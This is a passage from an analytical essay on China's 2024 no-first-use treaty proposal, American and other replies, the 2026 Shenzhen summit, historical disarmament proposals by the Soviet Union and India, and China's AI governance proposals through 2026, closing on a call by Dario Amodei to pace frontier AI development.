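The withdrawal clause weakens the promise. Its wording closely follows the clause in the 1963 test ban, but that treaty required three months' notice and the Chinese elements mention none. A government losing a war could leave the treaty and use a nuclear weapon the same day. Negotiators could easily add a notice period, but a harder problem would remain. The clause allows withdrawal when a country's supreme interests are threatened, which is when its leaders would be most tempted to use nuclear weapons first. They could therefore abandon a promise meant to hold in "any circumstances" when it mattered most.

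China proposed no way to check compliance. Yet *Nuclear arms control* (2024), a list of nineteen positions that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on the same day as the treaty elements, called on the United States and Russia to make drastic cuts to their nuclear arsenals in a "verifiable, irreversible and legally binding manner". Cuts are easier to verify than intentions, which partly explains the difference. But China could have offered some evidence about its intentions, such as information about where it keeps its warheads.

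China suggested that the five governments issue a political statement as an alternative to a treaty. This would have been much easier for an American president, who needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The five leaders had already agreed in a joint statement in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But a statement on first use would have harmed the United States almost as much as a treaty, because either would have immediately weakened its guarantee to its allies.

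### The companion papers

The treaty alone would have left every arsenal intact. China asked for much more in a second working paper of the same date, *Security assurances* (2024), which called for a binding international agreement not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. The Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating body in Geneva, would draft the agreement. In the meantime, each nuclear-weapon state would make the promise publicly and unconditionally.

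China then asked the states concerned to abolish "nuclear sharing" and "extended deterrence", and to bring home every nuclear weapon they had deployed abroad. Nuclear sharing is the NATO arrangement under which the United States keeps bombs in several European countries whose own aircraft could deliver them in a war. Until these arrangements ended, China asked the countries taking part to explain whether they were breaking the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its nineteen positions, the Foreign Ministry also said that all countries should abandon global missile defences and withdraw missiles and missile defence systems from foreign soil.

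These demands resemble the first measure of China's 1963 programme, which would have closed all foreign bases. Both would have mainly affected the United States, and the newer demands would have ended the nuclear part of its alliances in Europe and Asia. Russia, which announced in 2023 that it was placing nuclear weapons in Belarus, would have had to withdraw them, while China would have had none to withdraw.

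China did not make the no-first-use treaty depend on its other proposals, so the other four governments could have accepted it separately. The two working papers overlap at one point. Each party to the treaty would have promised to support an agreement protecting non-nuclear countries, and China wanted the negotiations on that agreement to cover the rights and duties of countries under an American guarantee. A cautious American lawyer would therefore have expected the treaty to lead to an argument about the alliances.

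### The replies

On 17 July 2024, five days after the date on the working paper, China suspended its arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held their first such talks in years only the previous November.

In August a State Department official told The Washington Times (2024) that the proposal had followed the suspension and was probably "an attempt to deflect responsibility" for China's unwillingness to hold serious discussions. The evidence does not support that order of events, since China dated its paper before it announced the suspension and Jenkins had known of a proposal months earlier.

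The charge that China did not want serious discussions is better supported. The United States had suggested several ways to reduce nuclear risks, and China had not answered. The official said that American diplomats in Geneva had also asked their Chinese counterparts about entering arms talks and received no response. China said it was ready to discuss no first use in depth among the five nuclear-weapon states, and its delegation put the proposal to the whole Geneva meeting in a speech collected by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute. But it had closed its channel for talks with the United States, the government whose agreement mattered most, over Taiwan, a dispute that had nothing to do with nuclear weapons. American officials had already complained in 1965 that China put Taiwan first.

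On 8 August, the American delegation explained in U.S. Mission Geneva's *Remarks in Subsidiary Body 4* (2024) why it rejected no first use. It said that American nuclear weapons deter "strategic attacks" and assure allies that they do not need nuclear weapons of their own. It also cited the Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy. The administration had considered no first use among other options in that review, but judged the risk unacceptable because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

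This answer was fuller than the one Sandy Berger gave in 1998, when he called first use a red line without explaining why. It also reflected a change in the military balance. In the 1990s, American planners could assume they would win a conventional war with China. By 2022 they were less sure, partly because of the missiles and ships China had built since. This buildup made the option of first use more valuable to them, and so made China's nuclear proposal harder to accept.

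The other three nuclear-weapon states did not take up the treaty either, and their policies conflict with it. Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. France reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot at an attacker who threatens its vital interests, which would nearly always be a first use. Russia moved further away from the proposal in November 2024, when it revised its doctrine to allow a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus. It kept its separate 1994 no-first-use promise to China, so China already had most of what it would have gained from Russia under the treaty.

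### New START and the demand that others cut first

China repeated its own pledge in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. By then, the five governments had agreed on neither a treaty nor a statement. China had hoped to include the wider proposal in the outcome of the review conference that opened in New York in April 2026.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. China had urged the two governments in July 2024 to extend or replace it. President Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, but China refused to take part.

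Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* gives the usual estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. China holds that the two larger powers must first make substantial cuts. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would gladly join talks the next day if the United States came down to China's level. China named no figure in its 2024 papers.

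With these numbers, the effect of a three-way agreement depends almost entirely on where the parties set the limit:

| Limit | Effect on the United States and Russia | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| A freeze at present stockpiles | They stop growing and keep a lead of about eight to one each | It stops in the middle of its buildup |
| A common ceiling of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads | They return to the old New START limit | It could more than double its whole arsenal |
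| A common ceiling of 600 warheads in all | Each gives up more than 4,400 | It stops at about its present level |

China has rejected three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia in general, without waiting to see what limit they would propose. A common ceiling at the New START level would not have restricted China's arsenal for years. Two concerns beyond the gap in arsenal size may explain the refusal. Any such treaty would bring inspections and declarations, which a country with a small arsenal has reason to fear if it relies on hiding its missiles to protect them. Accepting one ceiling would also have put China under pressure to accept a lower one.

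### The summit in Shenzhen

After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump said he had discussed nuclear arms control with President Xi Jinping and suggested that this was just the beginning. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, the White House's account of the visit dealt mainly with trade, while Beijing emphasized a broader strategic understanding.

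On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, in southern China, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. It was the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. Trump opened by saying they were uniquely placed to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons, but added that it was "not an easy thing to do, give them up".

Xi responded that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to Xinhua's official account, *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). He had used almost the same sentence in a speech in Geneva in January 2017, where he also compared nuclear weapons to the sword of Damocles. At the summit, he also proposed regular high-level meetings, and arrangements for crisis communication to reduce misjudgments and keep disputes from escalating.

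In Xinhua's account, Xi did not mention a no-first-use treaty. He may have raised it privately, or the agency may have left it out. If he did not raise it, he passed up a chance to press the two leaders who control most of the world's nuclear weapons on a proposal for which his government had already drafted terms. He instead made a demand that committed nobody to anything soon. Pressing for no first use would have embarrassed Putin, whose government had widened its grounds for using nuclear weapons two years earlier.

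The joint declaration has four numbered points. Nuclear weapons come last, after reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The English text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) covers nuclear weapons in two sentences. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no date, gave no numbers and did not mention abolition or first use.

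The White House published its version as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which lists Trump first and Xi last. Ozimek reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026) that the three governments' versions differ mainly in the order of the names. He traced the sentence about nuclear war to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and to the joint statement that the American and Soviet governments issued after their Geneva summit in November 1985.

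Few observers were impressed. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocked the leaders for repeating a 41-year-old vow while leaving out every war in progress. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) quotes Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, who called the sentence positive but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

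The promised dialogue is still a small change in China's position. In 2024 Beijing had broken off its talks with Washington and left the American ideas on reducing risk unanswered, and now it agreed to discuss that subject with both of the larger nuclear powers. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would stay in contact at working level. In 1964 Zhou Enlai had refused any meeting smaller than a summit of all countries, partly because China would have been the weakest at the table. In 2026 China was still the weakest of the three, but it hosted the meeting and helped to keep reductions out of the declaration. (AI came up as well, though only in general remarks.)

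### Does the buildup contradict the pledge?

The main objection to the Chinese proposal is that China is expanding its own nuclear arsenal. In her 2024 exchange with the senator, Jenkins said she had questions about how this buildup was compatible with a policy of no first use. The Pentagon estimated that the number of Chinese warheads was in the low 200s in 2020. The arsenal has since roughly tripled, and the Pentagon's 2025 assessment projected 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade.

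A larger arsenal is not in itself evidence of a plan to strike first. A country that intends only to retaliate has to consider how many of its warheads would survive an attack and get past the enemy's defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China wants 20 warheads to reach their targets. If one in five would survive an attack and half of those would get through, it needs 200. If better American missiles cut the share that survive to one in ten, and better American defences let through only two in five of those, it needs 500 for the same 20 to reach their targets.

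China also could not disarm the United States with 1,000 warheads, because American submarines at sea would survive and could destroy China in retaliation. American planners worry about a much smaller first use. If China were losing a war over Taiwan, it might fire one or two nuclear weapons at a military base or a fleet to frighten the United States into stopping. It could have done that with the arsenal it had forty years ago.

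The total number of warheads is therefore weak evidence for or against China's commitment to the pledge, and the types of weapon are better evidence. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and is accurate enough to attack a base such as Guam. The Pentagon thinks China probably wants a lower-yield warhead for it. A country that planned only to destroy cities in retaliation would have little use for such a weapon, although China could answer that it wants to be able to respond to a small nuclear attack with a small one.

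### Storage, alert and launch on warning

The best evidence that China means its pledge has been the way it stores its nuclear weapons. For decades it kept nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, many of them in a central depot in the mountains of Shaanxi province. Crews had to move the warheads and fit them to the missiles before China could fire. A government that expected to strike first might accept this delay, since it would choose when to attack, but it would be taking a large risk because the enemy might see the preparations and attack first. The arrangement better suits a force that expects to hide, survive an attack and retaliate hours or days later, which Chinese missile units have also trained to do.

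This practice also makes it partly possible to check the pledge. No one can inspect China's intentions, but satellites can monitor depots, roads and missile bases, and large movements of warheads would probably give some warning.

The evidence that China would keep its pledge is becoming weaker. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China might have begun keeping a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. China has also built three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, and the Pentagon reported in 2025 that it had probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Those missiles may not carry warheads, but an enemy can find and target fixed silos, so they are most useful to a country that plans to fire before the enemy's missiles arrive.

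That practice is called launch on warning. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards it and is building the satellites and radars it requires. Chinese military writers say that launch on warning is compatible with no first use. An influential 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science argued that China could launch once it was certain that nuclear missiles were on their way but before they landed, because the enemy would already have used nuclear weapons first.

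The argument holds if the warning is correct, but after a false warning China would start a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its promise. American and Soviet warning systems both produced serious false alarms during the Cold War. Launch on warning also undermines the older evidence, because it works only if the warheads are already on the missiles. The United States and Russia, which have the largest arsenals, have long kept missiles ready to launch on warning, so China would be copying them. The Soviet Union did so even after its 1982 no-first-use pledge, which other governments doubted.

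### The unclear cases

The Chinese government has never published an exception to its pledge, but Chinese officers and scholars have argued for years about how it applies in difficult cases.

| What happens | Would Chinese nuclear use break the pledge? |
|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon explodes on Chinese territory | No |
| China detects real nuclear missiles and fires before they land | Chinese strategists say not |
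| China fires on a false alarm | Yes, by mistake |
| Conventional missiles destroy some of China's nuclear forces | Yes, on the plain wording, though some Chinese writers would allow it |
| China uses a nuclear weapon against an enemy force on or near territory it claims, such as Taiwan | Yes, on the plain wording, though outside analysts have wondered whether China would agree |

The fourth case is the most likely to arise, because an American attack on China's conventional missiles could accidentally destroy nuclear ones nearby. A 2004 Chinese missile force textbook discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if a stronger enemy used conventional weapons against targets such as nuclear plants, large dams or the capital. Such threats may be bluffs, but a government that has promised never to strike first can make them work only if its enemy doubts the promise.

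Beijing has some reason not to say whether a conventional attack on its nuclear forces would release it from the pledge. Saying that it would would make the pledge conditional, while ruling it out would tell the United States that it could destroy Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional weapons and face no nuclear reply. Silence avoids both problems, but it leaves American planners free to assume that China would not keep the pledge after such an attack.

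None of this proves that the pledge is false. China stored its warheads separately from its missiles for decades, although this was inconvenient and somewhat dangerous, and that is better evidence of sincerity than any statement. The pledge probably describes fairly well how Chinese leaders expect to use nuclear weapons. It is a less reliable guide to what they would do if they were losing a war over Taiwan and thought their hold on power was at stake. American leaders would be no easier to predict in the same position, and under a mutual treaty China would have to trust an American promise that it could not check either.

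China's pledge has faced one serious test. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border, and Soviet officials hinted that they might attack China's nuclear plants. China put its small missile force on alert but did not use it. That is weak evidence of restraint, since a Chinese first strike would have led to China's own destruction. With 1,000 warheads, China's leaders would have more choices in a crisis, so the pledge would have to restrain them more than it restrained Mao.

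## Two other latecomers: the Soviet Union in 1946 and India from 1988

China made its proposals of 1963 and 1964 under Mao, during a quarrel with its main ally, so they may have had more to do with Beijing's particular circumstances than with being behind in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union in 1946 and India in 1988 were also behind, and each proposed a plan to abolish nuclear weapons.

### Who would disarm first

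In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and by the official American count it had nine. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's negotiator, told a new UN commission on atomic energy how the United States might give them up. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would control uranium and thorium from the mine onwards, run every plant that could make bomb material, and license and inspect other atomic work. It would also be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives.

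Most of this came from a report that advisers to the State Department had finished in March. Baruch added a demand for swift punishment and said no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole system was working, and he gave no date for that. He said a country needed "more than words" before it gave up a winning weapon.

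Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a draft convention that reversed the order. Governments would first outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report of 21 June. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* adds that Gromyko would discuss enforcement only after the convention took effect, and that he refused to give up the veto.

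| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys the world's uranium and takes over the dangerous plants, including any Soviet ones | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | Governments discuss how to check that everyone has complied |
| Who is exposed in between | The Soviet Union | The United States and its allies |
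| For how long | Until the control system is fully working | Until governments agree on checks, which might be never |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet government would have had to show foreigners where its uranium and its plants were while the United States still had atomic bombs that it could drop on them. Soviet scientists would also have had to stop learning how to build a bomb, which the Americans already knew. Until its last stage, the plan would have worked like a freeze. The United States would have had a large say in when that stage came, because most UN members were politically closer to Washington than to Moscow.

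Gromyko's convention was an equalizing proposal. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within months, while the Soviet Union had none to destroy. The United States was also bringing its troops home, and the Soviet Union still had a large army in Europe. The Soviet Union would have had to end its weapons programme, but nobody could have checked whether it did, and a government that kept building bombs in secret might have become the world's only nuclear power.

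Both plans ended in abolition, so wanting to abolish nuclear weapons does not distinguish the latecomer from the leader here. The two governments disagreed mainly about who should take the first risk. If fully carried out, Baruch's plan would have ended the American lead as well. He even wanted the Authority to spread its plants around the world, although he warned that a government that seized one might have a bomb within a year. In December he wrote that a ban was essential to any system of control, but that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it from those that cheated (Wilson Center, 1946).

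### Inspection and the veto

On 6 August, the first anniversary of Hiroshima, other delegates pressed Gromyko to say how anyone would discover a violation. The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) summarizes the discussion. Gromyko said he would rely on each country's own laws and on the Security Council. Luis Padilla Nervo of Mexico answered that this would be enough if private companies were the only ones able to make atomic weapons, but that a government might make them itself.

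Gromyko said that people exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it was incompatible with sovereignty. Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands pointed out that customs officers carried out border inspections every day and nobody thought these threatened sovereignty. Alexandre Parodi of France asked what would happen if the suspect had a veto. Gromyko referred him to the UN Charter, which would have let such a country block its own punishment.

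The technical obstacles were less serious. In September the commission's scientists, including the Soviet member, found no scientific reason to think that effective control was impossible, though the Soviet member added that they had only limited information.

Moscow later softened its position on inspection, according to cables from Joseph Stalin's files described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal by his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system. This was more than China offered in 1963 or 1964, although the Soviet Union could probably have used its Security Council veto to block inspections.

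Stalin seems to have made this concession to improve his case. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and he did not slow it during the talks. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

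American officials were not very flexible either. They disagreed among themselves about the veto but did not consider changing the main parts of the plan. In July 1946, while the commission was meeting, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific.

On 30 December the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's main proposals, by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to Kihss's report from the meeting, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The vote was not decisive, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the UN Security Council. Gromyko told the Council that the American proposals were one-sided and were meant to secure a monopoly for one country. In May 1948 the commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate, according to *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's (1972) study for the US Congress.

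One proposal from these years, a system of quotas for atomic production, closely resembles a compute cap because it would have limited an activity with both peaceful and military uses. Soviet officials drafted instructions on it in November 1948. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the Soviet position was that quotas were of no use unless governments also prohibited atomic weapons. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

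### What Moscow accepted later

The Soviet Union accepted narrower limits once it had an arsenal of its own. It signed the test ban in 1963, when it had about a seventh as many warheads as the United States. In May 1972 it agreed to a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles, which each side would check by satellite. By then it had more of those launchers than the United States, though still far fewer warheads. In 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases under a treaty abolishing medium-range missiles. Gromyko, who had called inspection incompatible with sovereignty in 1946, was then the Soviet head of state.

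These dates suggest that a latecomer can accept a freeze before it reaches full equality, once the freeze no longer leaves it in serious danger. But other things had changed while the Soviet arsenal grew. Stalin had died in 1953, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, and satellites had made some inspections unnecessary. Any of these could have made agreement easier even if the balance of weapons had stayed the same.

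The Soviet Union also continued to make sweeping disarmament offers after it caught up. In January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. The Soviet Union had more warheads than the United States at the time, so he did not make the offer because it was behind.

### India's plan of June 1988

On 9 June 1988, India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, proposed to a special session of the UN General Assembly that every country make a binding commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons in three stages by 2010. The UN General Assembly's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Fourteenth Meeting* (1988) contains his speech.

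In the first stage, the United States and the Soviet Union would halve their strategic arsenals, and all testing and production of nuclear weapons and weapons material would stop at once. Governments would negotiate a convention against the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and in return the countries able to build them would promise not to. By the end of the century, a single international system would check that nobody was making new ones. Gandhi also wanted cuts in conventional forces, arguing that nuclear disarmament could not go beyond a certain point without them.

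Gandhi was responding to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had refused to sign for twenty years and which he wanted to replace, and not to any new limit offered to India that year. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China met that deadline by a little over two years, but India exploded its first device in 1974 and could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons. Gandhi called it unacceptable that the nuclear powers were free of all controls while other countries were "policed against their production", and compared this to the old claim that colonialism was a civilising mission.

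His plan would have required India to give up more than the Soviet plan of 1946 would have required of Moscow. India would have given up the option of building a bomb in the first stage, perhaps twenty years before China had to destroy its last warhead, and India's promise would eventually have been verifiable. The plan would still have put India on an equal footing with the nuclear powers, since they would have lost all the weapons that set them apart.

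Gandhi offered no new step that India would take alone, such as opening its nuclear plants to inspectors. He could point to India's restraint, since it had not tested again in fourteen years. He told the Assembly that India, left to itself, "would not want to touch nuclear weapons", but asked what choice it had when the great powers put tactical considerations ahead of stopping the spread of those weapons. He probably had Pakistan in mind, since the United States was then overlooking Pakistan's nuclear programme in return for help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. According to later Indian accounts, Gandhi told his scientists within about a year of the speech to prepare usable weapons.

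The plan had little effect. According to the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, Indian diplomats said later in 1988 that it had won appreciation in the Non-Aligned Movement. But the political scientist George Perkovich, quoted in CNDP India's *Tackling the U.S.-North Korea Standoff*, thought the proposals "too lofty to have a practical impact", especially on the nuclear powers.

There is better reason to think India meant its offer than to think the Soviet Union meant its own in 1946. A sympathetic commentary in CounterPunch (2013) describes the plan as a summary of positions India had held since 1947. Jawaharlal Nehru, Gandhi's grandfather, had called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and India signed the 1963 test ban, which China rejected. A country that expected to stay without nuclear weapons had good reason to want others to give them up. Gandhi may have wanted abolition and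 also wanted a bomb in case abolition failed.

### India after it armed itself

India's response to the complete test ban of 1996 was closer to what China had done in 1963. During the negotiations, India asked the nuclear powers to commit to abolishing nuclear weapons within a fixed time, and it refused to sign when they would not. By then, India had carried out one nuclear explosion and the United States more than a thousand.

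On 11 and 13 May 1998 India announced that it had tested five nuclear devices. Within weeks it offered to discuss a no-first-use agreement with Pakistan and other countries, and that summer it declared no first use its policy. The promise was a small concession toward Pakistan, which had a smaller army than India, and a somewhat larger one toward China, which had a stronger army. In 2003 the Indian government added an exception that China's pledge lacks, reserving the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons.

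India kept calling for abolition. After the tests, Gandhi's Congress party, then in opposition, called his plan the "sheet anchor" of the external side of its nuclear policy and began redrafting it as a treaty, according to Mani Shankar Aiyar's *Towards a Nuclear-Weapons-Free and Non-violent World Order*. Manmohan Singh, the Congress prime minister, returned to the plan in a speech at a conference in June 2008 (Outlook India, *PM Inaugurates International Conference on "Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons"*). In 2010, the year by which Gandhi had wanted every nuclear weapon eliminated, Aiyar told the UN on India's behalf that the world was "no nearer attaining that goal" than in 1988 (BusinessGhana, *Intl community nowhere near goal of N weapon free world*, 2010).

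A government risks little by making such speeches while the other nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm. In 2017 more than 120 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but India, like China and every other nuclear-armed country, stayed away from the negotiations. The Indian government said it wanted to negotiate a convention in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any member can block a decision. Its objection had some merit, because a ban without the nuclear powers would disarm nobody. But it could have joined the negotiations and argued for the staged, verified plan it had recommended since 1988.

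India has accepted limits that let it keep its weapons. It has not tested since 1998. Under an agreement with the United States, it opened the reactors it listed as civilian to international inspectors, and in return other countries ended a long ban on selling it nuclear fuel and equipment. It keeps its military plants closed to inspectors and still refuses to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### France and Pakistan

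France was a latecomer too, and like China it stayed outside the test ban, but it did not campaign for abolition.

Unlike China, France had American nuclear weapons helping to protect it from the Soviet army, so abolition would have left it worse off. Even so, it is not a perfect exception, because Charles de Gaulle made a small equalizing proposal. On 29 July 1963, two days before China published its programme, he dismissed the test ban as of little practical importance and said he would rather discuss getting rid of the missiles, aircraft and ships that carry nuclear weapons. France had very few such delivery systems. De Gaulle did not develop the proposal into a programme or send it to the world's governments.

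Pakistan tested in May 1998, two weeks after India. It did not produce a plan for worldwide abolition like Gandhi's, and it has refused to promise no first use because it fears defeat by India's larger army. But from 1974 onwards it made proposals for South Asia alone: a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone, a joint declaration with India renouncing nuclear weapons, and simultaneous entry by both countries into the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, which was ahead of Pakistan and would have given up more, refused because these proposals would have left China's weapons untouched.

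Pakistan has also resisted a freeze. Since 2009 it has blocked talks in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. It argues that ending production without addressing existing stocks would make India's larger reserves a permanent advantage, so it wants the talks to cover those stocks.

### What these cases can prove

The Soviet Union and India, like China, made sweeping counterproposals, but France and Pakistan were also behind and did not. A narrower claim fits all five countries better. A latecomer tends to reject a limit that would leave it permanently behind, and any alternative it offers usually removes the advantage that threatens it most. India's alternative had to include China, while Pakistan's only had to include India. France had the least reason to ask for abolition because its ally had the world's largest arsenal.

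Whether a country promises no first use seems to depend on the strength of its army. China and India made the promise when they had larger armies than most of their likely opponents. The Soviet Union made it when it had the strongest army in Europe, and Russia dropped it when its army was in decline. France and Pakistan, which feared being outnumbered, never made it. A latecomer's pledge of no first use is therefore poor evidence of how that country will respond to a limit on the technology itself.

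There is very little evidence for even the narrower claim. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and these five are the ones whose diplomacy is easiest to compare. Britain and Israel also armed without calling for worldwide abolition on anything like China's scale. The claim about a latecomer's main threat comes from the same cases it explains, so those cases can't be used to test it.

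The cases are also not independent. In 1963 Moscow accused Beijing of copying its disarmament programme from earlier Soviet proposals. If that was even partly true, the Soviet and Chinese plans are closer to one example than two. India built its bomb partly because China had one, and Pakistan built its bomb because of India. All five were also dealing with the same weapon, and governments may behave differently over another technology.

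## China's AI proposals and its reply to calls for a slowdown

In 1963 and 1964, China asked the countries ahead of it to destroy their nuclear weapons. On AI, it has mostly asked the United States to share the technology. None of its main proposals since 2018 would limit how much computing power a country or company may use.

The nature of the technology probably explains most of the difference. China would have been safer in a world without nuclear weapons, but it wants AI for its factories, hospitals and army. A latecomer that wants a technology for itself has little reason to propose abolishing it, and can also shrink the leader's advantage by getting better access to it.

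### The proposals from 2018 to 2026

China came closest to proposing a prohibition in April 2018, at a meeting of government experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its delegation said it would support a new agreement against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that it did not want to ban their development.

It also defined these weapons very narrowly, as lethal weapons that operate without any human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of the circumstances or the target, and can learn from their surroundings so that their abilities grow beyond what people expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. A drone that picked its own targets would fall outside the definition if its operator could still call it off.

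Under the ban, the United States would therefore have given up almost nothing, and China no more than that. As in 1964, Beijing put a limit on use first, but back then it also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while this time it kept the right to build autonomous ones. China was investing heavily in military AI and may have expected to do well in it. In November 2023 it abstained when a UN committee voted to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons.

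Xi Jinping announced a much broader proposal, the Global AI Governance Initiative, in Beijing on 18 October 2023. The Chinese government said all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that developing countries should have more say in governing it. It wanted governments to keep AI systems under human control and test them according to their level of risk. It opposed "technological monopolies" and one-sided measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. It also called for AI technology to be publicly available on open-source terms.

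The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China one day earlier. China must have drafted the initiative before then, but the United States had imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, and the passage on supply was plainly about them. Accepting the initiative in full would have required the United States to lift the controls and American companies to publish technology that they sell. China would have had to give up much less. That makes the initiative an equalizing proposal, although it was a nonbinding declaration.

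In July 2024 China took a milder version to the UN General Assembly. Its resolution encouraged richer countries to help poorer ones acquire the skills and equipment to use AI, and called for a business environment that does not discriminate between countries. More than 140 countries sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The United States supported it, which was easy to do because such resolutions are not binding and this one left out military AI.

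The Chinese government published a thirteen-point AI action plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published a plan for winning the AI race. The Chinese plan called for more data centres and computing power, especially for developing countries, which is nearly the opposite of a cap on compute. It also called for open-source cooperation, common standards and an exchange of information about threats.

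On the same day, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states reportedly signed its founding agreement in July 2026. That would be about a fifth of the number that had sponsored the resolution, perhaps because membership commits governments to more than sponsorship did. The United States would have no obligations to the organization unless it joined.

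Xi raised open-source AI again in September 2026, with a proposal at a summit of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes Russia and India. Open-source AI usually means that a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Chinese companies often do this already, while the leading American companies mostly sell access and keep the weights secret. The American companies would therefore lose more from a general move to open models.

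| Proposal | What the United States would have to share or stop | What China would have to share or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using autonomous weapons, 2018 | Using weapons that nobody can control or call off | The same |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Its chip controls, and its companies' secrecy about their best models | Secrecy about its own companies' models, where they still keep it |
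| UN resolution, 2024 | Nothing binding, though it agreed to help poorer countries | The same |
| Action plan, 2025 | Nothing binding, though it would share technology and warnings about threats | The same |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2025–2026 | Nothing, unless it joined | Probably money and technology for the other members |
| Open-source proposal to BRICS, 2026 | Nothing directly, but its companies would face more free competition | Models that its companies could otherwise sell |

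Open models also make it harder to keep AI under human control, which Xi says he wants. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can hardly withdraw it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Supporters of openness answer that outsiders can examine an open model for faults and that no single company or country can control it. Both arguments have some merit, but Beijing has not explained how it would release models widely and still control the most dangerous systems.

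China has taken no unilateral step on AI comparable to its 1964 no-first-use pledge. It could, for example, promise not to train systems above some level of capability until it has a way to test them. Chinese companies release their models without waiting for American companies to do the same. This does give away technology, but it also helps them win users from competitors who are ahead.

### Amodei's call to slow down

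On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to "pace" their work on the most advanced systems. He worried that they were improving faster than the industry's ability to control them. The Insider, citing a Washington Post report, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that weekend to work together to restrain the pace of development.

Amodei wanted an independent evaluator inside each company, with the same access as an employee while a model is in training. If a model showed certain dangerous abilities, it would reach a checkpoint and the company would have to respond. Unlike a compute cap, this checkpoint would depend on the model's abilities rather than how much computing power went into it.

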